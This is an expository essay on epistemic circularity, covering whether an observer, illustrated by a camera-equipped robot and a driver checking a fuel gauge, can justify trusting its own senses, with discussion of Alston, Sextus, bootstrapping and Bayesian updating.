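# Whether an agent can justify trusting its own experience without already trusting it

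## What has to be justified, and what may be assumed

Every observer, whether a person with eyes and ears or a machine with sensors, learns about its surroundings through its own inputs and cannot compare those inputs with the world independently. One question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, is whether an observer can have good reason to trust its inputs when any check on them seems to use them again. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, took this to be the most basic question in the field. A related question is what an agent should conclude about itself once it has shown that another agent, with experience much like its own, is wrong about nearly everything it perceives.

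Suppose a robot knows a room only through its camera. The image shows a chair by the door, so the robot believes that a chair is there. To justify this belief, it can look again or roll closer, but a second look uses the same camera, and the robot can tell that it has moved only from changes in the image. In this debate, "experience" means whatever inputs an agent forms its beliefs from, and experience is valid, or reliable, when it dependably leads to true beliefs about the agent's surroundings. Whether the robot is conscious makes no difference here.

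The Greek physician and sceptic Sextus Empiricus raised this problem in the late second century CE. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he granted that honey appears sweet and doubted only whether it is sweet. In a later passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, he compares the mind to someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him, and so cannot say whether the picture is a good likeness.

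The robot may start where Sextus does, by taking for granted that its image contains a chair shape. Even this relies on sources of belief other than perception. A source is any way of forming beliefs, such as perception, memory, introspection or reasoning. The robot has to register its own image, remember the last one and compare the two. Every question about the camera can also be asked about memory or reasoning, but people arguing about perception normally set those questions aside for the time being.

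### Three claims about one camera

The robot's question runs together three claims that need separate treatment:

- A chair stands by the door now, as the image shows.
- The camera generally leads the robot to true beliefs about the room.
- There is a room, that is, a world outside the robot's own states.

A reliable camera can be wrong about one chair in bad light, and a frozen camera can be right about it by luck, if nobody has moved the chair since the camera froze. The room can also exist while the camera misreports everything in it, so a proof of an external world would by itself do little to justify the robot's trust in its camera. But if most of the robot's beliefs about the room are true, the room must exist. The claim of general reliability matters most, because an agent that acts on its experience needs its next belief to be right as well as its present one.

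The philosopher William Alston stated that claim precisely for human perception in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He proposes that people and their world are such that beliefs about nearby physical things "are or would be generally true", provided people base them on sense experience in the usual way and form them in the kinds of situation they typically meet.

The words "would be" mean that reliability is a tendency, not a record of past results. A new camera can be reliable before it has taken a picture, and a run of good results is only evidence of that tendency. The restriction to typical situations matters more. Alston does not require that perception would yield true beliefs in a world run by a deceiving demon, or in a scene rigged to deceive. The robot's camera does not become unreliable because someone once props a cardboard chair in the doorway as a prank.

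This makes the claim easier to defend, but it does not answer the sceptic. Suppose the robot has spent its whole working life connected to a false simulation. Then false images are its typical situation, and its beliefs about a physical room are generally untrue in the circumstances that count. A sceptical hypothesis is a supposition like this one, in which one's experience is just as it is but mostly misleads. On Alston's formulation, the robot needs to establish that its experience is generally reliable in the situations it normally meets, but the formulation leaves open whether that is true.

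It also leaves open how finely to divide sources of belief. The same belief about a tree can be attributed to seeing trees, to seeing trees close up or to sense experience in general, and these may differ in reliability. The robot's camera might detect furniture reliably but not glass. Alston sets this question aside because the difficulty of justifying reliability arises however the sources are divided.

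Alston concludes that a belief in the reliability of perception needs adequate reasons. He thinks that this reliability is not self-evident, and that anyone who finds it so is mistaking a strong inclination to accept it for self-evidence. It is also unlike a claim about one's own present conscious state, which one might plausibly accept without further grounds. The reasons might come from a record of past success, or from a less direct argument, such as that evolution would not have preserved creatures whose senses mostly misled them. Reid disagreed that reasons are needed, and his alternative is discussed below as one of the possible solutions to the ancient problem.

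### Being justified, justifying, convincing

The question "Can the robot justify its trust in the camera?" can be read in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from writers switching between them.

*Being justified* is a state. Alston observes that how a colleague looks and talks can justify a person in thinking the colleague is angry, even if the person can't list the cues or build an argument from them. If that is right, the robot's belief about the chair might rest on a good ground even though the robot has never argued for anything. Philosophers disagree about what being justified requires. Externalists hold that facts the believer need not know, such as the camera's actual reliability, can be enough. Their opponents hold that the believer must have some grasp of why its ground is a good one.

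*Justifying* is the activity of producing reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. Alston says that for this to work, one must be justified in the premises but need not have gone through the activity of justifying each one, since nobody could ever begin if that were required.

Whether an argument is convincing depends on its audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes two senses of showing that something is true. The epistemic sense requires a good argument from justified premises, while the dialectical sense requires an argument that the listener will accept as sound. A sound argument from justified premises may still fail to convince someone who rejects the premises.

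Alston describes a demand stronger than any of these, for what he calls "full reflective assurance", which requires a defence of every premise used to defend a belief, and of every premise in that defence. He argues that nobody can have this for any belief. To defend a belief from perception, the thinker cites a principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified. To defend the principle, the thinker has to defend the reliability of perception, because on Alston's view, which he admits is controversial, such a principle is acceptable only if the way of forming beliefs that it approves is reliable. The reasons for thinking perception reliable then come either from perception again or from another source, about which the same demand arises. Human beings have only a handful of sources, so the search soon returns to one already used.

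Alston concludes that one can justify any particular belief as firmly as one likes, but cannot also justify everything that the justification relies on. This seems right, and it narrows the robot's task. No agent with a finite set of sources can certify all of them at once, so the robot's failure to do so is no particular reason to distrust its camera. A sceptic will answer that the robot wanted to know whether it is justified, and that it helps little to learn that it might be, if the facts are favourable. The complaint is fair, and it applies to every view that makes justification depend on whether the facts are favourable.

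### Two kinds of circular argument

An argument is *logically circular* when its conclusion appears among its premises:

> The camera is reliable.
>
> Therefore, the camera is reliable.

The inference is valid, since any claim follows from itself. But it cannot establish anything, because anyone entitled to the premise is already entitled to the conclusion.

*Epistemic circularity* is harder to spot. An argument has it when it defends the reliability of a source from premises that one could accept only by relying on that source:

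> At noon the camera showed a chair by the door, and a chair was by the door.
>
> Therefore, the camera is reliable.

One case is weak evidence, but a list of a thousand such cases, called a *track-record argument*, would have the same structure. None of the premises states the conclusion. The problem is that the robot can establish the second half of the premise, the part about the actual chair, only by using its camera. In Alston's account, the robot need never have formulated the thought that its camera is reliable, but it assumes this in practice each time it takes the image to be true, and it would have to appeal to that thought if someone challenged the premise persistently enough.

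So whether an argument is epistemically circular depends on what the person using it relies on, not on what its sentences say. An engineer who walks into the room and sees the chair can assert the same premise by relying on her eyes instead of the camera. She can check her eyes by calling a colleague, setting up a second instrument, or having a third instrument read the second, but someone eventually has to look at a dial.

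Alston calls a source *basic* when any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability would use premises drawn from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are basic for human beings. He does not claim to have proved this, and he leaves room for an argument from pure reason like the one Descartes attempted. By this definition, a robot's camera need not be basic if the robot also has touch sensors, since touch might supply the premises for an argument that the camera is reliable, but the robot's sensors taken together are a much better candidate for a basic source.

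### The problem of the criterion

Sextus wrote against philosophers who claimed to have a criterion of truth, a standard for telling true impressions from false ones. The Stoics, for instance, believed that some impressions have a character that guarantees their truth. Sextus's attack rested on the principle that anyone who cannot identify an impression as true should not form a belief based on it. Most ancient schools found this principle natural, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* calls it a core intuition of the period.

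In modern dress the problem has two premises, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for an arbitrary source K:

1. One can know that a belief from K is true only if one first knows that K is reliable.
2. One can know that K is reliable only if one first knows that some beliefs from K are true.

If K is the robot's camera, the robot must know that the camera is reliable before it can know that a chair stands by the door. But to know that the camera is reliable, it must first know some truths it has learned through the camera, such as that the chair is there. Each piece of knowledge has to come before the other, so the robot never acquires either.

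A second sensor raises the same problem. Suppose the robot bumps into the chair to confirm the image by touch. By premise 1, it must know that its touch sensors are reliable before it can learn anything from them, and by premise 2, knowing this requires known truths from touch. If the robot turns to a third sensor for those truths, both premises apply to that sensor too. Either the chain goes on forever, which is impossible with finitely many sensors, or it returns to a sensor already used, or it stops at something the robot merely assumes. Sextus foresaw all three outcomes, and he remarks of the last that an opponent may assume the opposite just as credibly.

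Premise 1, the *prior-knowledge requirement*, says that a source yields knowledge only if one first knows that it is reliable. The philosopher Stewart Cohen stated a weaker version in 2002, which requires knowing that the source is reliable but not knowing it first. An agent might therefore come to know what the source tells it and that the source is reliable at the same time, once its beliefs about the world and about its own senses fit into one coherent whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the agent can get there by the same circular reasoning the requirement was meant to prevent, and that the weaker version changes only when the agent gains the knowledge. Ruling out that reasoning takes the strict version, but this leads to a worse problem, logical circularity, because knowledge of reliability would have to precede itself.

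There are three ways out.

One option is to *reject premise 1* and hold that a source can give knowledge before the agent knows anything about its reliability. Externalists accept this, and so do defenders of default trust, the view that experience justifies belief by itself until something counts against it. The problem is that knowledge of reliability then seems too easy to get. If the robot may learn about chairs from a camera it hasn't checked, it seems free to use what it has learned to conclude that the camera is reliable.

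One option is to reject premise 2, so that the agent's assurance of reliability comes from somewhere other than known truths. Reid held that the reliability of human faculties is a first principle, which we know directly by common sense. But common sense is itself a source, so under premise 1 an agent can gain this knowledge from it only by already knowing that common sense is reliable. Others say that the agent needs only an entitlement rather than knowledge, meaning a right to take reliability for granted without evidence. They then have to explain why such a right has anything to do with truth.

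*Accepting the conclusion.* Sextus sets the arguments against a criterion of truth beside the arguments for it, finds neither side stronger and suspends judgement. He does not assert that no criterion exists, since that would also be a dogma.

Another way of dividing the field comes from Roderick Chisholm, the American philosopher who did most to revive the problem in the twentieth century. He asks two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? A *particularist* assumes some answers to the former and works out criteria from them, which amounts to denying premise 1. A *methodist* assumes a criterion and uses it to sort beliefs, which amounts to denying premise 2. The sceptic holds that neither question can have an answer before the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains, Chisholm thought that all three beg the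 question against their rivals, scepticism included, because the sceptic just assumes that neither question has an independent answer. (Later writers have found more positions; Andrew Cling counts eight that avoid scepticism.)

Chisholm still chose particularism, though his case for it is slim. He objects that a methodist's starting criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, and that its empiricist form rules out much of what people ordinarily take themselves to know. For his own view he offers little beyond the remark that we do know many things, which particularism already assumes. He was open about this weakness. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) suggests that one has hardly begun to philosophize until one sees how unappealing every solution is. His survey does establish that scepticism also rests on assumptions. The sceptic's two premises need support as much as anyone's, and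 premise 1, despite its initial appeal, is a strong claim about knowledge that many philosophers reject.

### Three tests

If every position assumes something, we have to compare attempts at justification by what they assume and what they establish from it. Three questions help with this comparison.

An argument for trusting a source is epistemically circular only if its premises rely on that source being accurate. "The image showed a chair" just reports the camera's output, and the robot can accept it while doubting everything about the room. "A chair was there" relies on the camera being right. A surprising amount is possible using only premises that report the output.

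*Would the argument have come out the same if the source were bad?* Reid remarked on the folly of finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Honest or not, he will say yes. One can turn this thought into a measure with the help of *credence*, which is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A *prior* credence is the one an agent holds before the evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the credence it should hold afterwards:

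P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior credence in a hypothesis H, P(E | H) is how probable the evidence E is if H is true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. One finds P(E) by multiplying prior by probability for each rival hypothesis and adding up the results. Suppose that the robot stands still, takes two frames a second apart and finds that they agree about the chair. It is considering three hypotheses about its camera, with invented numbers:

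| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability that the frames agree | Prior × probability | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera is good | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.64 |
| The camera produces random noise | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| The camera shows steady footage of some other room | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |

The products sum to 0.70, and dividing each product by that sum gives the last column. Credence in a good camera has risen from 0.50 to 0.64. Credence in false footage has also risen, and only random noise has lost credence. A good camera is still exactly twice as credible as false footage. If agreement had been equally probable on all three hypotheses, no credence would have changed.

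Philosophers have argued over the same point without the numbers. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick hold that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. Alvin Goldman suggests that vision may meet this condition, because if vision were unreliable, its errors would be random and the resulting contradictions would reveal the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the errors may instead be systematic, in which case they would not produce such contradictions. The table shows why both can seem right, because consistency is good evidence against random error but no evidence against systematic error. Dretske and Nozick's condition has trouble as a strict requirement on all knowledge, since some ordinary inductive knowledge fails it. We can keep the idea behind the condition without that requirement by asking how much more probable the evidence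 is on one hypothesis than on another. This doesn't explain where the 0.50 came from, and much of the dispute about trusting experience is about that number.

Alston concedes that an epistemically circular argument could not persuade someone who really doubts that perception is reliable. Anyone who rejects its reliability, in practice as well as in words, will reject perceptual premises too. The argument can still help someone in Descartes' position, who trusts his senses from day to day but wonders whether he has any reason to. The doubter who can't be persuaded has a parallel in Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis with a prior credence of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

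The agent may also doubt its own experience, and may have good reason to. A *defeater* is a reason that removes the support for a belief, either by showing the belief false or by showing its source untrustworthy. If the robot touches the spot by the door and finds empty air, it has a defeater for its belief about the chair. If a technician leaves a message that the camera has been replaying last week's footage, the robot has a defeater for every belief it got from the camera, including the true ones. The philosopher Michael Bergmann points out that circular reasoning cannot restore support lost in this second way. Someone who seriously doubts their colour vision cannot remove the doubt by checking the colours they see, because their beliefs about those colours have lost their support. Similarly, after the technician's message, collecting more frames of the chair cannot restore the robot's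 confidence. It needs something that does not depend on trusting the camera, such as its bumper or a second message.

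## Testing experience against its own record

The obvious way to test whether a source of belief is reliable is to check how often it has been right. Alston's first example is a visitor who glances at the kitchen window and correctly believes, from what she sees, that a goldfinch is just outside. Suppose we collect a large and varied sample of perceptual beliefs, and 97% of them are true. A record like that would be enough to show that a weather forecaster is reliable.

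Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, break the argument into steps. With the goldfinch filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. On many occasions my experience indicated something about my surroundings, such as a goldfinch at the window.
2. On those occasions, what it indicated was true.
3. So my experience indicated these things and they were true.
4. So my experience was accurate about them.
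5. So my experience is generally a reliable guide to my surroundings.

Introspection and memory supply step 1. Step 3 joins the two premises, step 4 restates the result, and step 5 is an ordinary generalisation from a sample. For step 2, the host needs to know that the visitor was right about the goldfinch, and he finds this out by looking out of the window.

### Trying to keep perception out

He could instead consult a camera trained on the window, but then he would have to look at the photographs. Alston also considers a check in which nobody looks at the bird or at a picture of it. Astronomers used Newton's mechanics to work out that Neptune existed, and where it was, before anyone had seen it. If ecology became that exact, an ecologist might deduce that a goldfinch must have been at the window at noon. But her laws would rest on years of observation, and to apply them she would need facts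 about this garden that somebody had observed.

A more popular argument appeals to perception's success, but we have to use perception to confirm that success. The argument is that people who rely on their senses can predict, and so control, much of what happens, which would be surprising if their senses mostly misled them. Alston agrees that success of this kind would indicate reliability. But a cook who predicts that the water will boil finds out whether it has by looking at the pan. Similarly, different people generally agree about what is in front of them, but we have to hear what they say to know this. Someone could start from the weaker premise that predictions *appear* to come true, but would then have to argue that reliability best explains the appearances, which is no longer a track-record argument.

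Scientific study of the senses can't avoid this circularity either. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga points out that a scientist who wants to know whether human faculties are reliable must find out what people believe and then check whether it is true, and she uses her own human faculties for both. Alston argues that perception has no non-circular defence, and Plantinga thinks he comes as close to establishing this as philosophers ever come to establishing anything important.

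### How the circular argument could still justify its conclusion

Alston argues that the track-record argument may still be able to justify its conclusion.

He says that an argument justifies a belief only if the person is justified in believing the premises and the premises support the conclusion. The argument must also be able to give the conclusion justification it would not otherwise have. A circular argument seems unable to do this. If the host must be justified in thinking his eyes reliable before he may believe the goldfinch is there, then he no longer needs the argument by the time he has its premises.

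The host may not need that prior justification. Alston considers the principle that a person is justified in a belief if they hold it because things perceptually appear that way and they have no overriding reason against it. This is a version of default trust, and it does not require the person to have any justified view about their senses. If the principle is true, then when it looks to the host as if a goldfinch is there, he is justified in believing that one is. He is also justified, by introspection, in believing that his experience indicated this. He combines the two beliefs, does the same on many other occasions, and generalises to a justified belief that his senses are reliable, which he did not have before. He relied on his senses in practice at every step, but a person can do that without being justified in believing that their senses are reliable.

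The same result follows from any theory on which perceptual beliefs can be justified without a prior justified belief that perception is reliable. *Reliabilism*, the best-known form of externalism, is one such theory. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if and only if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. If the host's eyes are reliable, his premises are justified even if he knows nothing about his eyes.

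Alston also argues that it is too much to require a prior justified belief. Suppose that the goldfinch experience isn't enough to justify the host, and that he must also be justified in thinking such experiences reliable. The experience and this further belief together form a richer condition. By the same reasoning, the richer condition isn't enough unless he is also justified in thinking that beliefs formed under that condition are reliable. Either the demand repeats forever or at some point it is enough that a condition holds. "But if at some point," Alston asks, "why not at the outset?" An opponent might answer that one step is better than none, because a person with good reason to trust their eyes has something that a person with only the experience lacks. That reply is fair, but the opponent must still explain where the good reason comes from.

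Alston's conclusion is explicitly conditional, and leaves open whether anyone is in fact justified in believing that perception is reliable. He has shown that circularity does not prevent such justification if perceptual beliefs are justified in the way he describes and the generalisation is sound.

The host may notice what he is doing and feel that it is a charade to assume a principle, use it to get premises, and then use those premises to support the principle. Alston replies that this may shake the host's confidence but does not change his epistemic situation. If he carries the reasoning through, he has justified his belief, even if he doubts that he has. This is hard to accept, and it holds only while his doubts are about the argument, since serious doubts about his eyes would defeat his justification for the premises.

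### The crystal ball

In 1993 Alston added a reservation that matters more than his defence. A crystal-ball gazer can check the ball's past predictions by consulting the ball, and will find an excellent record. If the ball is reliable, that record justifies the gazer's trust in it, just as the host's record justifies his trust in his eyes. But Alston says that to tell someone a source can be shown reliable if it is reliable is "to offer a stone instead of bread". The same can be said of any source, however disreputable, and someone who asks whether a source is reliable wants to sort the trustworthy sources from the rest.

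Reid makes the same complaint in his remark about asking a man whether he is honest. Bondy and Delaplante (2011) quote Bergmann's courtroom version in *Against epistemic circularity*. A juror doubts a witness named Hank. Another juror mentions overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy, and the first declares the matter settled. A longer record would not help. If Hank has made a thousand statements and the only evidence for each is his word, the jury knows no more about his honesty than it did after one.

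Lynch and Silva report that Alston repeated the reservation in 2006, writing that such an argument does not help someone who is unsure and wants to find out. So Alston holds that a circular argument can justify its conclusion, but that we can't use one to find out which sources to trust. The two claims are consistent if justification can depend on facts the believer can't check. The gazer and the host have records that look equally good to them, but if only the host's eyes are reliable, then only the host is justified. Most of the later argument has been about whether this view of justification is acceptable.

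### The gas gauge

Jonathan Vogel made that argument concrete in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne. Her car has a gas gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out the case, she looks at the gauge on many different days and each time reasons as follows:

> The gauge reads "F".
>
> The tank is full.
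>
> So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

On other days she puts in "half" or "empty". After some weeks she has a long list of matches and no failures, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. On the simple reliabilist theory, she is justified throughout. She is justified in her belief about the needle because her eyes are reliable, and in her belief about the tank because the gauge is reliable. She gets from these beliefs to her conclusion by elementary logic and a generalisation from many cases.

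Almost nobody thinks that Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. Vogel called her procedure *bootstrapping*, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. An ordinary driver, though, has other evidence about her gauge. Bondy notes in a footnote to *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that the needle sinks as one drives and rises when one fills the tank, and each of these is a check on the gauge. To exclude these checks, Bondy suggests that Roxanne never drives the car but switches it on every day to see the fuel level.

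Titelbaum removes the final generalisation, which one might otherwise blame, by supposing that Roxanne somehow knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She can then look once, conclude that the gauge matches the tank on this occasion, and deduce that it is always right.

The fault is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that the tank is either full or empty, with equal chances each day, and that Roxanne is considering two hypotheses. Either the gauge is perfect, or its needle points to full or empty at random, whatever is in the tank. She starts at even odds, 1 to 1. In the form for odds, Bayes' rule is:

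new odds = old odds × P(E | perfect gauge) / P(E | random gauge)

Her evidence E is that the tank level she worked out matches the reading. But she worked out the level from the reading, so a match is certain on both hypotheses. The fraction is 1/1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many matches she records. The readings themselves don't help either, since "full" comes up half the time whether the gauge is perfect or random.

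Suppose she also has a dipstick that is right 90% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with the gauge. If the gauge is perfect, the two agree whenever the dipstick is right, so the probability of a match is 0.9. If the gauge is random, they agree half the time. Each match therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge is perfect rather than random by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and ten matches multiply them by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357.

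| What she compares with the gauge | Probability of a match, perfect gauge | Probability of a match, random gauge | Odds after ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level she inferred from the gauge | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A dipstick that is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 357 to 1 |
| A dipstick that is right 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |

Checking the gauge against the dipstick can also produce evidence against the gauge, which Roxanne's original procedure cannot do because it never produces a mismatch. A mismatch has a probability of 0.1 if the gauge is perfect and 0.5 if it is random, so it divides the odds that the gauge is perfect by five. After nine matches and one mismatch, those odds would be about 40 to 1.

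The 90% figure presumably comes from someone who poured measured amounts of fuel into a tank, dipped the stick and looked at the mark. That person relied on their eyes, and Roxanne relies on hers when she reads the stick, and on her memory when she counts the matches. The calculation also works only if the dipstick's errors are independent of the gauge's. If her "dipstick" were a phone app that took its figure from the same sensor as the gauge, a match would again be certain and would not change the odds.

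This needn't bother Roxanne, who was asking about her gauge and doesn't doubt her eyes. But if perception is a basic source in Alston's sense, the host can't check perception as a whole independently, the way a dipstick can check a gas gauge. Anyone who concludes from the gas gauge case that a source always needs an independent check must also require one for the senses, and there doesn't seem to be one.

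### Knowledge that comes too easily

Vogel concluded that reliabilism is false because it allows bootstrapping. Richard Fumerton had reached a similar verdict in 1995. He wrote, "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and said the same of memory and induction. He called the circularity "pathetic" and thought that anyone who agreed had a powerful reason to reject externalism.

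Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is much wider. He used *basic knowledge* to mean anything one can know from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Reliabilists allow basic knowledge, and so do many philosophers who think that knowledge depends on evidence but that one can know something from one's evidence without first knowing that such evidence is a reliable sign of it. Cohen objects that all these theories make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. He called this the *problem of easy knowledge*, and the name is still used. He supported his claim by constructing a bootstrapping case for each theory in turn but, as Titelbaum points out, this is not a general proof.

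Ernest Sosa tried to soften the problem by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is just true belief from a reliable source, while *reflective knowledge* also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and why they can be trusted. On this account, Roxanne's daily beliefs about her tank are only animal knowledge. But she can still reason from them to the reliability of the gauge, as before, and doing so gives her the coherent view that reflective knowledge requires. Cohen and James Van Cleve both objected that this reasoning is no harder than it was, and that Sosa has only changed what we call its results.

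Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory which forbids bootstrapping is exposed to scepticism, by the same reasoning as in the problem of the criterion. He would rather accept knowledge that is too easy than have no knowledge at all.

This argument relies on the drawbacks of the alternative and doesn't make bootstrapping look any better. It would be decisive if there were only two options, but there may be others. Someone could hold that we have a right to trust our senses from the outset without having earned it. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, argues that circular arguments fail whether their premises are easy or hard to justify. If little is required, the arguments either support good and bad sources alike or let people bootstrap without effort. If evidence that the source is reliable is required, the argument needs its own conclusion as a premise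 and becomes logically circular. He infers that we should look for justification that doesn't consist in evidence.

### Is the fault only in persuasion?

Peter Markie and James Pryor have defended a more permissive view of circular arguments. We use arguments to persuade one another, and perhaps a circular argument seems wrong only because it fails to convince doubters. If so, it can justify a belief even though it can't persuade a sceptic.

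Bergmann also separates harmful from harmless circularity, but by the believer's state of mind. Circularity is harmful when the person seriously doubts or questions the source, or ought to. Seriously questioning a source here means at least withholding judgement about it. On this view, the juror went wrong by taking Hank's word despite doubting him. Bergmann thinks a circular argument can give knowledge of a source's reliability when the person neither doubts the source nor ought to. He adds that anyone who rejects scepticism and thinks some beliefs are justified without inference must accept some circularity of this kind.

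Roxanne's case tests both views. She isn't trying to persuade anyone and has never thought to doubt the gauge, but she has no information about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the failure to persuade and the failure to remove doubts can't be the only things wrong with circular arguments, because Roxanne's argument seems just as empty when neither is at issue. The arithmetic supports this, since her odds stayed at 1 to 1 even though nobody had raised an objection.

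Bergmann has a possible reply, since his definition covers people who *ought* to be questioning the source. Once Roxanne asks whether the gauge is reliable and sees that she has no evidence, it would be reasonable for her to withhold judgement. Her circularity would then count as harmful, which is the verdict we wanted. But the same reasoning seems to apply to the host if he asks whether his eyes are reliable and sees that he has no independent evidence. If his lack of evidence obliges him to withhold judgement too, circularity is harmless only for people who have never asked the question. To avoid this, Bergmann needs a reason why the host may go on trusting his eyes when Roxanne may not go on trusting her gauge, and circularity can't be the reason, since both arguments are circular.

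Bondy and Delaplante go further and hold that circular track-record arguments never justify anything. Many bad sources, such as crystal balls, can produce favourable records that look no different from a good source's, so someone with only such a record has no reason to think their source is a good one. Bondy and Delaplante try to show this in terms that a reliabilist must accept, by arguing that inferring reliability from a circular argument is an unreliable process because circular arguments support so many bad sources. If that worked, reliabilists could answer Vogel's objection by denying that Roxanne's conclusion is justified. A reliabilist who wants to keep the circular argument for perception can reply that the relevant process is the narrower one of inferring reliability from what one *sees*, which is reliable if sight is. Bondy assumes that reliabilists have some way to decide how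 finely to divide processes, and his argument works only if that way doesn't select the narrow process.

His second point, which does not depend on it, is that a source's testimony about itself adds nothing to a reason one already has to trust the source, and can't supply such a reason if one has none. Even Melchior (2024), who tries to explain in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* why bootstrapping is unpersuasive, attributes this to principles of rational coherence rather than to any failure of justification to pass from premises to conclusion. On that account, explaining why bootstrapping is unpersuasive does not settle Roxanne's question.

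### Locating the mistake

Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2010 that Roxanne's reasoning is spoiled, not by doubt, but by her using her own conclusions as if they were fresh evidence. She has observed only a series of needle positions, and these alone don't make it likely that the gauge is reliable. She infers tank levels from them, then treats the levels as extra evidence that can support a claim the needle positions could not. Weisberg rejects such reasoning in general, so he doesn't have to blame reliabilism for it.

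Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think this ban is too sweeping and that fairly modest restrictions would block Roxanne's reasoning without it. They draw on an older debate in the philosophy of science, which makes the worry about a sweeping ban easy to see. A physicist may use a law to calculate a constant from one set of measurements, then use that constant to test the same law on another set. She has relied on the law in testing it, but the new measurements could still have refuted it.

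Titelbaum builds his diagnosis on the idea that a test which can't count against a claim can't count for it. He describes a King of England who has heard, from an unreliable source, that the visiting jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and every story he tells that evening is true. It would be absurd for the King to go to bed thinking that he now has evidence. Titelbaum calls such a procedure a *no-lose investigation*, and defines it by three conditions:

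- The investigator is not yet justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

If bootstrapping works, and Roxanne knows enough epistemology to know that it works, she meets all three conditions before she looks at the gauge.

For credences, Bayes' rule excludes no-lose investigations. An agent's present credence must equal the average of the credences it might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by the probability of each outcome, so if no outcome could lower the credence, none could raise it. With the dipstick, Roxanne has a 0.7 chance of a match, which would raise her credence that the gauge is perfect from 0.5 to about 0.64, and a 0.3 chance of a mismatch, which would lower it to about 0.17. The weighted average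 is still 0.5.

Externalists have a reply to this, which is why the dispute continues. Roxanne knows only that she will be justified *if* the gauge is reliable. If it isn't, she will follow the same steps and end up unjustified without being able to tell. So she can't say in advance that she will be justified, and the principle about averages doesn't apply to her. Titelbaum proves that no-lose investigations are impossible if people can always recognise when they lack justification, but externalists deny that people always can. He finds that such investigations can also be ruled out by accepting scepticism, by holding that we are entitled to trust basic sources like perception without evidence, or by giving up *closure*, the principle that someone who is justified in some premises is also justified in whatever follows from them.

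Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect-Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, finds a further mistake in the reasoning, which he presents as one of its defects. He thinks it contains a hidden assumption about how knowledge carries over from one time to another, and misapplies perfect recall, the principle that an agent keeps what it has learned.

### What would have happened if the gauge were bad

Dretske and Nozick's condition, that one would not have believed the thing had it been false, is now usually called *sensitivity*. It offers another account of the mistake, but accepting it means giving up closure. Suppose that the tank is full and the gauge works. If the tank had been empty, the needle would have pointed to empty and Roxanne would not have thought the tank full, so her belief about the tank meets the condition. Her belief about the needle does too. Her belief that the needle matches the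 tank fails, because if it hadn't matched, she would still have read the level off the needle and believed that it did. On this account, she knows that the tank is full and that the needle points to full, but not that the two match, which plainly follows. Her belief that the gauge is reliable also fails because, as Stewart Cohen observed, she would hold it even if the gauge weren't reliable.

That describes the mistake well, but the condition still has trouble with inductive knowledge, as Vogel had pointed out in 1987. If you left ice cubes in the sun on a hot afternoon and went out for several hours, you know that they have melted, even though you would still believe this if by some fluke they hadn't.

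The verdict on Roxanne also depends on how the gauge would fail. Random faults would show up as inconsistency, as Goldman suggested for vision. If Roxanne looks repeatedly at a parked car's gauge over one minute, a perfect gauge will give the same reading each time, while a random one will repeat its first reading only half the time. Ten repetitions after the first look would favour the perfect gauge by 1,024 to 1. She can work this out without inferring the tank level, as long as she can assume that nobody is adding or draining fuel. So a source's own output can contain evidence about its reliability, and bootstrapping ignores this evidence because it counts every reading as a success.

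But a needle stuck at "full" would also give the same reading ten times, and so would a gauge wired backwards, so the repetition doesn't change the odds between a working gauge and either of these faults. Roxanne could catch a stuck needle only if she knew something about the tank that she hadn't read off the gauge, such as that she had just driven two hundred miles.

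## Checking the senses against each other, and explaining their agreement

A driver who remembers a long trip can tell that a fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong because she has information about the tank that didn't come from the gauge. People check their senses in the same way all the time. A straight stick looks bent where it enters the water, but someone who runs a hand along it feels no bend. A robot whose image shows a chair by the door can check by rolling forward to see whether its bumper touches the seat. This is a simple example of an idea found in classical Indian philosophy, that successful action confirms perception.

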